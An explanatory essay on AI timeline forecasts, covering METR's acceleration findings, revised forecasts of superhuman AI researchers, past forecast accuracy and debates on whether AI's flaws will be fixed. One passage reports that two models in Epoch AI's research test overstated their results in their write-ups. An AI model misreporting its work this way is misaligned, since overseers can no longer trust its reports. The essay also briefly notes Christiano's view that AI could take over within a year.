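METR's assessment surprised the AI Futures Project. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, had been January 2030.

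The group estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, by combining METR's doubling with its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which implied the fastest progress. They then estimated the date of SAR in several new ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
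|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

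The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them use data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on staff reports. The earliest date is also the least reliable, because it rests on simulations that predicted an event the model had given less than a 4% chance, and they may have done so for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion. The date moved later when they also required simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, since uplift was then growing more slowly than in most of the simulations they had kept.

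The group warned that it had published quickly and might have made errors. Such a large change calls for caution because the main new evidence was a single report whose most important parts remain secret. METR's November update on time horizons showed no sign of a second acceleration in 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models might still be improving faster, but public data do not yet confirm this.

Cotra went further than the group's forecast, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A toy model by Tom Davidson, which the AI Futures Project also used, produces a similar result, but it assumes that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement through better software alone. That assumption requires b to be below 1, which METR's assessment cannot establish because people still take part in Anthropic's research. METR reported finding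 no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI's research test

By contrast, Google DeepMind, which also uses AI for most of its programming, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

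If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace, so a steady index does not prove that AI contributes little. But DeepMind's result weakens the case for treating Anthropic as typical, and it fits METR's finding that the acceleration looks smaller when other developers' models are included.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was more optimistic in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. The rate of progress may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting help that keeps progress going without speeding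 it up. The October report is better evidence about the rate because it is based on a measured trend.

Epoch AI tested the harder part of research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could invent one.

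In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. If people choose the experiments and AI carries them out, research can go much faster even though AI cannot yet find a good new method by itself. In April, Anthropic had described the acceleration as stronger in engineering than in research judgement. The failures are stronger evidence against SAR in 2027, because a company would still need its human researchers until AI had good research taste too. But the results cover only two models on one task and agents on two questions, and both models in Epoch AI's test already have more capable successors.

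### Changes of mind, and reasons for doubt

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics.

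Progress in mathematics makes rapid progress in AI research more plausible, since both require difficult technical reasoning. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require a large experiment. AI can therefore practise mathematics far more easily than choosing experiments.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued years ago in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the world gradually. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants developers to pause until they are much better at controlling AI and keeping it secure.

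Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was less surprised by METR's findings. He had already accepted what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal progress, and he thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months before. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz also thought some people were overreacting. On 18 November he put the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

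The researcher Ege Erdil remained much more sceptical. In a debate on 27 November, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI with similar ability before 2028. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

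## How accurate past forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2016. They cover test scores, mathematical discoveries, AI companies' revenue and AI's effects on jobs. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

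The table gives examples of errors in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Digest survey, which asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025. Most of them found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

| Forecaster | Date made | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | When AI will make radiologists obsolete | By 2021 | Hospitals still employ them |
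| AI researchers | 2016 | When AI will prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | May 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Same question | 2037 | May 2026 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Whether AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | Yes, in July 2025 |
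| Elon Musk | 2024 | When AI will be smarter than any one person | By the end of 2025 | Not by then |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |
| AI Digest survey | Around the end of 2024 | Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Around the end of 2024 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
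| Dario Amodei | 2025 | When AI will write 90% of code | Within 2025 | Not by then |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Todd | 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
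| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

### Test scores

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has produced the clearest comparison of superforecasters with experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
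|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. But the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

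Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

People in the AI Digest survey forecast test scores much better. They were unusually confident about AI, with half expecting HLMI by 2030, and their median forecasts for 2025 were close on four of five benchmarks. Their forecast was somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual score of 80.9%) and far too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62%, against 82%).

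The survey respondents' forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly because of when the survey ran. While it was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

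After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that AI models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but models passed it within months. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 is 40.7%, which agrees with the 40% in Todd's review. Experts in a Forecasting Research Institute study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expected 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Models had passed both scores by September 2026.

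Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a score can rise once it is above the lowest values. If a model's odds of solving a problem double at a steady rate, it takes five doublings to go from 2% to 40% and four more to pass 90%. Someone who expects a score to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will forecast far too little progress in the middle of the scale.

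The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which passed only the public's forecast. This makes the case less clear than Todd suggests when he writes that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. Still, the best figure had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so in less than three weeks AI made most of the gain that experts had expected over eight months.

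In the spring, the median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. METR's November results already imply a horizon of roughly eight hours, though on a different set of tasks, so the experts' forecast was almost certainly too low.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, which was 28 years too late. In September 2026, AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists that result as still to be confirmed, but AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is enough to show that the forecast was too late.

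Other forecasters were not much closer. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040, but only a 10% chance by 2027. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

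Whether some of these forecasts can be judged yet depends on their exact wording. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may not count.

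### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Since 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI has asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander checked their median dates against what AI had done by June 2023.

The 2016 forecasts looked very accurate. Researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did. He counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than forecast and six that were late. The dates in his table give at least seven late ones, but neither count shows a strong bias towards optimism or pessimism. Only one result fell outside the range that the researchers had been 90% sure of. They had expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds*, and it hadn't.

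The 2022 survey asked the same questions, but its forecasts looked very inaccurate. AI reached nine milestones earlier than forecast and none later. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that researchers had expected to take four to ten years. They had also expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but Alexander judges that a program reached that level in 2019.

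Nine milestones arrived early and none late, but that count makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. A fairer test uses the researchers' probabilities. They had given each of eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as it did. If those probabilities had been sound, no more than about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early.

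Alexander suggests that researchers were choosing a number of years from the present rather than a date. Someone who thinks a task is hard but possible may say "six years" in both 2016 and 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though the same habit produced both. The surveys partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between them, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had firm views and no new evidence.

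The researchers were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the real order was 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master *Angry Birds* first, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote. They expected it to prove theorems worthy of a top journal last, in 2037, and researchers in 2016 had predicted 2066. An OpenAI model met that standard in May 2026, when it disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

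Some of the grading is a matter of opinion. Alexander marks human-level transcription of accented speech as achieved in the table for 2016 but as not achieved in the table for 2022.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of checkable claims about 2025 and 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the real pace of change for each numerical claim as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, they had revised it to about 75%.

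The individual results varied widely:

- **Programming tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%.
- **Company value.** OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading companies.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, when the scenario had $18 billion. Todd adds that Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September 2026, far above the $38 billion that the scenario gave its largest company.
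- **Time horizons.** Growth was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group published with the scenario, which contained an error.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, which gave between 58% and 66% in February. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The choice of method changes the result at least as much as the new data did. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, though they published each grade in a spreadsheet for others to check.

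Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace of progress to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, companies go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, progress at 65% of the predicted pace would move that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and in February they allowed for this and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

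This adjustment assumes that the later part of the scenario is right about everything except speed. We can't infer from a company's revenue in 2025 whether automated coding leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known people made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. Five had come due by August 2026, and only one of those was correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman made the four incorrect predictions.

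In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton's mistake was probably more about how much of the job is reading scans than about the technology.

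Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 is vaguer, but it was wrong on any ordinary reading. The best model at that point still failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, such as adding page numbers to a document.

Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. Across the software industry, that did not happen by the end of the year. His prediction was closer to the truth for leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code.

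Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a similar passage in *AI 2027*, which said that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025, as fairly accurate. They cited the coding agent Claude Code, which was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. Either grade is reasonable, because agents had become common among programmers but were still rare almost everywhere else.

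Todd judged that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while AI Forecast Ledger found one success in five, mostly because their methods differ. AI Forecast Ledger scores each prediction as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never comes true. Todd looked at how late the events were, and found that things company leaders expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger also chooses the "loudest" predictions, and modest ones seldom attract attention.

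### Revenue, jobs and output

Even enthusiasts underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for the end of 2025, about half the real figure. Roughly 40% of the shortfall came from the survey's outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on revenue from August 2024. By December 2024, revenue was about $6.4 billion, and applying the growth respondents expected to that figure gives about $22 billion. For 2026, Todd writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

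Forecasts of small effects on the wider economy have held up much better. In early 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, and most other forecasters agreed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

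The survey records executives' impressions, and a firm might not notice a gain of half a per cent, but effects on the scale of an industrial revolution would have been hard to miss. The survey also dates from early 2026, so it can't reflect the more capable models released since.

AI companies' revenue can grow fast without much effect on the economy, because $100 billion, though a large sum for two companies, is only about 0.3% of annual US output, which is about $30 trillion. People have also taken up AI at work slightly faster than forecasters expected. According to Todd, most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

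*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports a similar split in an older competition with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

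### What short-range accuracy implies about AGI dates

How well people forecast the last two years is little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found that people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term dangers such as human extinction.

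People can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil expects AGI much later than Lifland does, largely because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards it. By the end of 2025 a model had scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks, where human experts score 1. That didn't enable any company to replace its researchers, because real research involves huge amounts of code, several projects at once and slow, unclear feedback. Similarly, *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that by autumn 2026 mathematicians and AI had solved only 10 of the 49 problems in FrontierMath's collection of unsolved problems, five of them by AI alone, though models were answering over 90% of the ordinary FrontierMath questions.

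Many of the questions also depend on the same thing, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. If the tournament's four results on AI were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four scores. If the four results are counted as one event, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. Todd's review has the same problem, since faster progress after 2024 explains most of the underestimates in it.

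The forecasts that can be checked early are a biased sample. A prediction of AGI by 2027 will be proved right or wrong within about a year. A prediction of AGI in 2060 can be proved too late at any time before then, but can't be proved right until 2060. Early assessments will therefore include near-date forecasts and any late-date forecasts already proved wrong, but not the late-date forecasts that will prove right. This may make late-date forecasts look less accurate than they eventually turn out to be.

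Since 2022, forecasters who expected AI's rapid progress on tests to slow down soon have repeatedly been wrong. This record weakens one argument for late AGI dates. Someone who still expects AGI in 2060 needs a different reason, such as doubt that skill at tests will carry over to most work.

Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have come due. The next large group comes due in 2030 and includes the question of whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI specialists gave it 9%.

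## The argument that AI's flaws will be fixed

Some enthusiasts draw a broad conclusion from AI's rapid progress on tests, that what AI does badly today is no guide to what it will do badly in a few years. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Critics point to a gap, meaning something people can do that current AI does badly or not at all.
2. Developers closed similar gaps within a few years of critics pointing them out.
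3. This gap is of the same kind.
4. Developers will therefore close it too, and the criticism will lapse.

Rare exceptions to the argument still matter for forecasts, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. A single lasting flaw could delay it for decades, even if all the others were fixed on schedule.

### Turing's reply to his critics

Turing answered an early version of the criticism in 1950. People told him that machines might do many things but "you will never be able to make one to do X". Their examples of X included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which had very little storage and could each do only one narrow job.

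The argument that flaws will be fixed is also a generalisation from a small sample. Turing warned that such generalisations are reliable only when the sample is very wide, and gave the example of English children who decide that everybody speaks English. Someone who has watched developers fix a dozen flaws and concludes that they will fix the rest could be making the same mistake.

He also noticed that people are less impressed by a machine's ability once they learn how it works, because they find the method "rather base". Later writers called a similar habit the AI effect, in which people stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine masters it. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, developers could fix every flaw in AI and still not satisfy the critics.

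Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable, though. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence because people who play it well can usually do other difficult things. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing else, which showed that a machine can play great chess without being generally intelligent.

### Alexander and Marcus

In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) described what he saw as a repeating cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Gary Marcus, shows it failing at simple tasks and argues that these tasks require real understanding. A bigger model of the same type then does them, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

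Alexander tested this on nine prompts from a January 2020 article in which Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In 2022 an advanced version of GPT-3 gave the correct answer, three. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts right, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. He then gave the newer version 4.5 out of six on a separate set of prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

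This supports the second premise, but it is a small sample of short questions from one critic's articles. Sarma and colleagues offer broader support, noting that models often come close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release.

Alexander did not think the pattern proved Marcus wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which would say hello again if a user said hello mid-conversation. A new version could fix that without getting any closer to human intelligence. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he limited his claim to particular minor problems with one image generator. Marcus had offered to bet that he could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access, and Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to succeed.

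Marcus and Alexander disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus wrote that he considered the failures evidence, but not proof, against relying on larger models. He put the chance that AGI will need a fundamentally new approach at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. Both therefore thought bigger models of the same kind would probably not be enough. They differed more over whether AGI would need programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as in algebra. Marcus gave this an 80% chance and Alexander 34%.

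### The bet on image generation

In June 2022 a reader called Vitor challenged Alexander's claim that better models would soon fix the mistakes of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The program often included everything a user asked for but combined the parts wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought fixing this would require AI that truly understood the world.

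They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox and a stained-glass picture of a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one or more of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recorded the results:

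| Date | Image generator | Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, when he counted three correct prompts, but professional markers at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, accepted only one. The marking was still uncertain later, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted four correct prompts for that model, one more than Alexander did. GPT-4o's pictures were hard to dispute, and the agreed judge, a blogger known as Gwern, ruled that Alexander had won.

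In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that AI had mastered the underlying skill of building a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

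Memorised prompts probably don't explain the whole improvement, since Marcus also tried a different prompt, and GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist at a nightclub holding a frisbee with a basketball balanced on it, each in the requested colour. Alexander reported that the model failed on a longer prompt of his own. Their tests suggest that it could reliably combine a few parts but not many. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember long instructions after hearing them once, and expected AI to succeed once it could draw a picture in stages and check each one. Marcus blamed limits inherent in language models and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

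The bet does not show that size alone fixed the problem, because the design also changed. DALL-E 2 used a separate image generator, whereas GPT-4o generates images with the same model that processes text. Marcus also cited AI's poor results on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, but by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

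### Whether the flaws are of the same kind

Most of the flaws in Alexander's examples were cases of weak performance. The third premise extends that record to every other criticism, including some that call for quite different answers:

| Criticism | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performance | AI draws a bicycle with the wrong number of wheels | Better results on new examples |
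| Missing faculty | AI cannot learn on the job | A new method, or a substitute that works as well |
| Limit of principle | No language model can avoid making false statements | A mistake in the proof, or evidence that people share the limit |
| Objection not about ability | Nobody is accountable for AI's mistakes | Laws, contracts or different conduct by companies |

When AI does something poorly, it usually improves by degrees, so forecasters can measure its progress and extend the trend. They have much less to measure when AI lacks an ability altogether. For example, an AI model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A new employee gradually learns which colleague to ask and which rules nobody follows, but the model keeps such lessons only if it or its developer writes them down and gives them back to it later. A larger model may use its notes better, but its weights still won't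 change. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that a panel of researchers in 2025 listed continual learning among the abilities AI lacked, along with long-term planning and memory of particular events.

Developers may not need to reproduce human memory, because good enough notes might serve the same purpose. Marcus suggested in 2022 that a larger system combining a language model with a separate memory for storing and retrieving statements would count as a new approach. Many of today's agents partly fit this description. A missing faculty can therefore stop mattering even if people still disagree about whether the critics were right.

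Some objections to AI are not about its ability, so better performance alone cannot answer them. A model that writes better novels has still learned from the same books, whether or not their authors agreed, and a court cannot fine a program for giving bad medical advice. Wider use of AI can make such problems worse. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what the state of New York needs at peak demand. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, concludes that greater capability and wider use have made most long-standing ethical concerns "much worse". It gives the example of romance scammers who use AI to change their faces during video calls.

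These objections have little bearing on when human-level AI will arrive, unless they lead to laws or shortages that slow development. But the argument that AI's flaws will be fixed as models improve doesn't cover them.

### Claimed limits of principle

If a flaw were impossible to fix, past fixes of other flaws would be irrelevant. The best-known recent claim that a flaw is impossible to fix concerns hallucination, in which a language model states false things as if they were true.

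*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) adapts a classic method of proof from logic. It numbers all possible language models and all possible questions, then constructs a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. In that world, every model is wrong about at least one question. The proof is sound, but the question a given model gets wrong may be one that nobody would ever ask.

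Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala reached a more practical result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that mentions them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text.

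*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues, argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" never has to state a falsehood. Models guess partly because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

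They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with confidence p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, so it does better to decline.

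OpenAI's figures for a test of short factual questions show that the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts o4-mini slightly ahead. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and the GPT-5 model scores −4.

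Declining to answer questions makes a model more honest but doesn't add to its knowledge. A company could hardly replace its lawyers with a system that declines to answer half the questions it gets. The remaining problem is weak performance, and developers can work on improving both the model's knowledge and its estimates of how likely its answers are to be right.

Turing faced a similar objection in 1950, based partly on his own theorem that for any computer there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. This reply seems sufficient for human-level AI, which only has to match people. He also accepted that a machine that learns by generalising from examples will sometimes reach false conclusions.

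### Why the remaining gaps may be harder

Even if developers could close every gap, past closures would tend to make the next ones look easier than they are. Suppose there are 20 gaps. Ten are easy, each with a 50% chance of closing in any year, and ten are hard, with a 5% chance. These numbers are invented to show the effect, and the table gives averages:

| Year | Easy gaps left at the start | Hard gaps left at the start | Share of all remaining gaps that close during the year |
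|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 14.8% |
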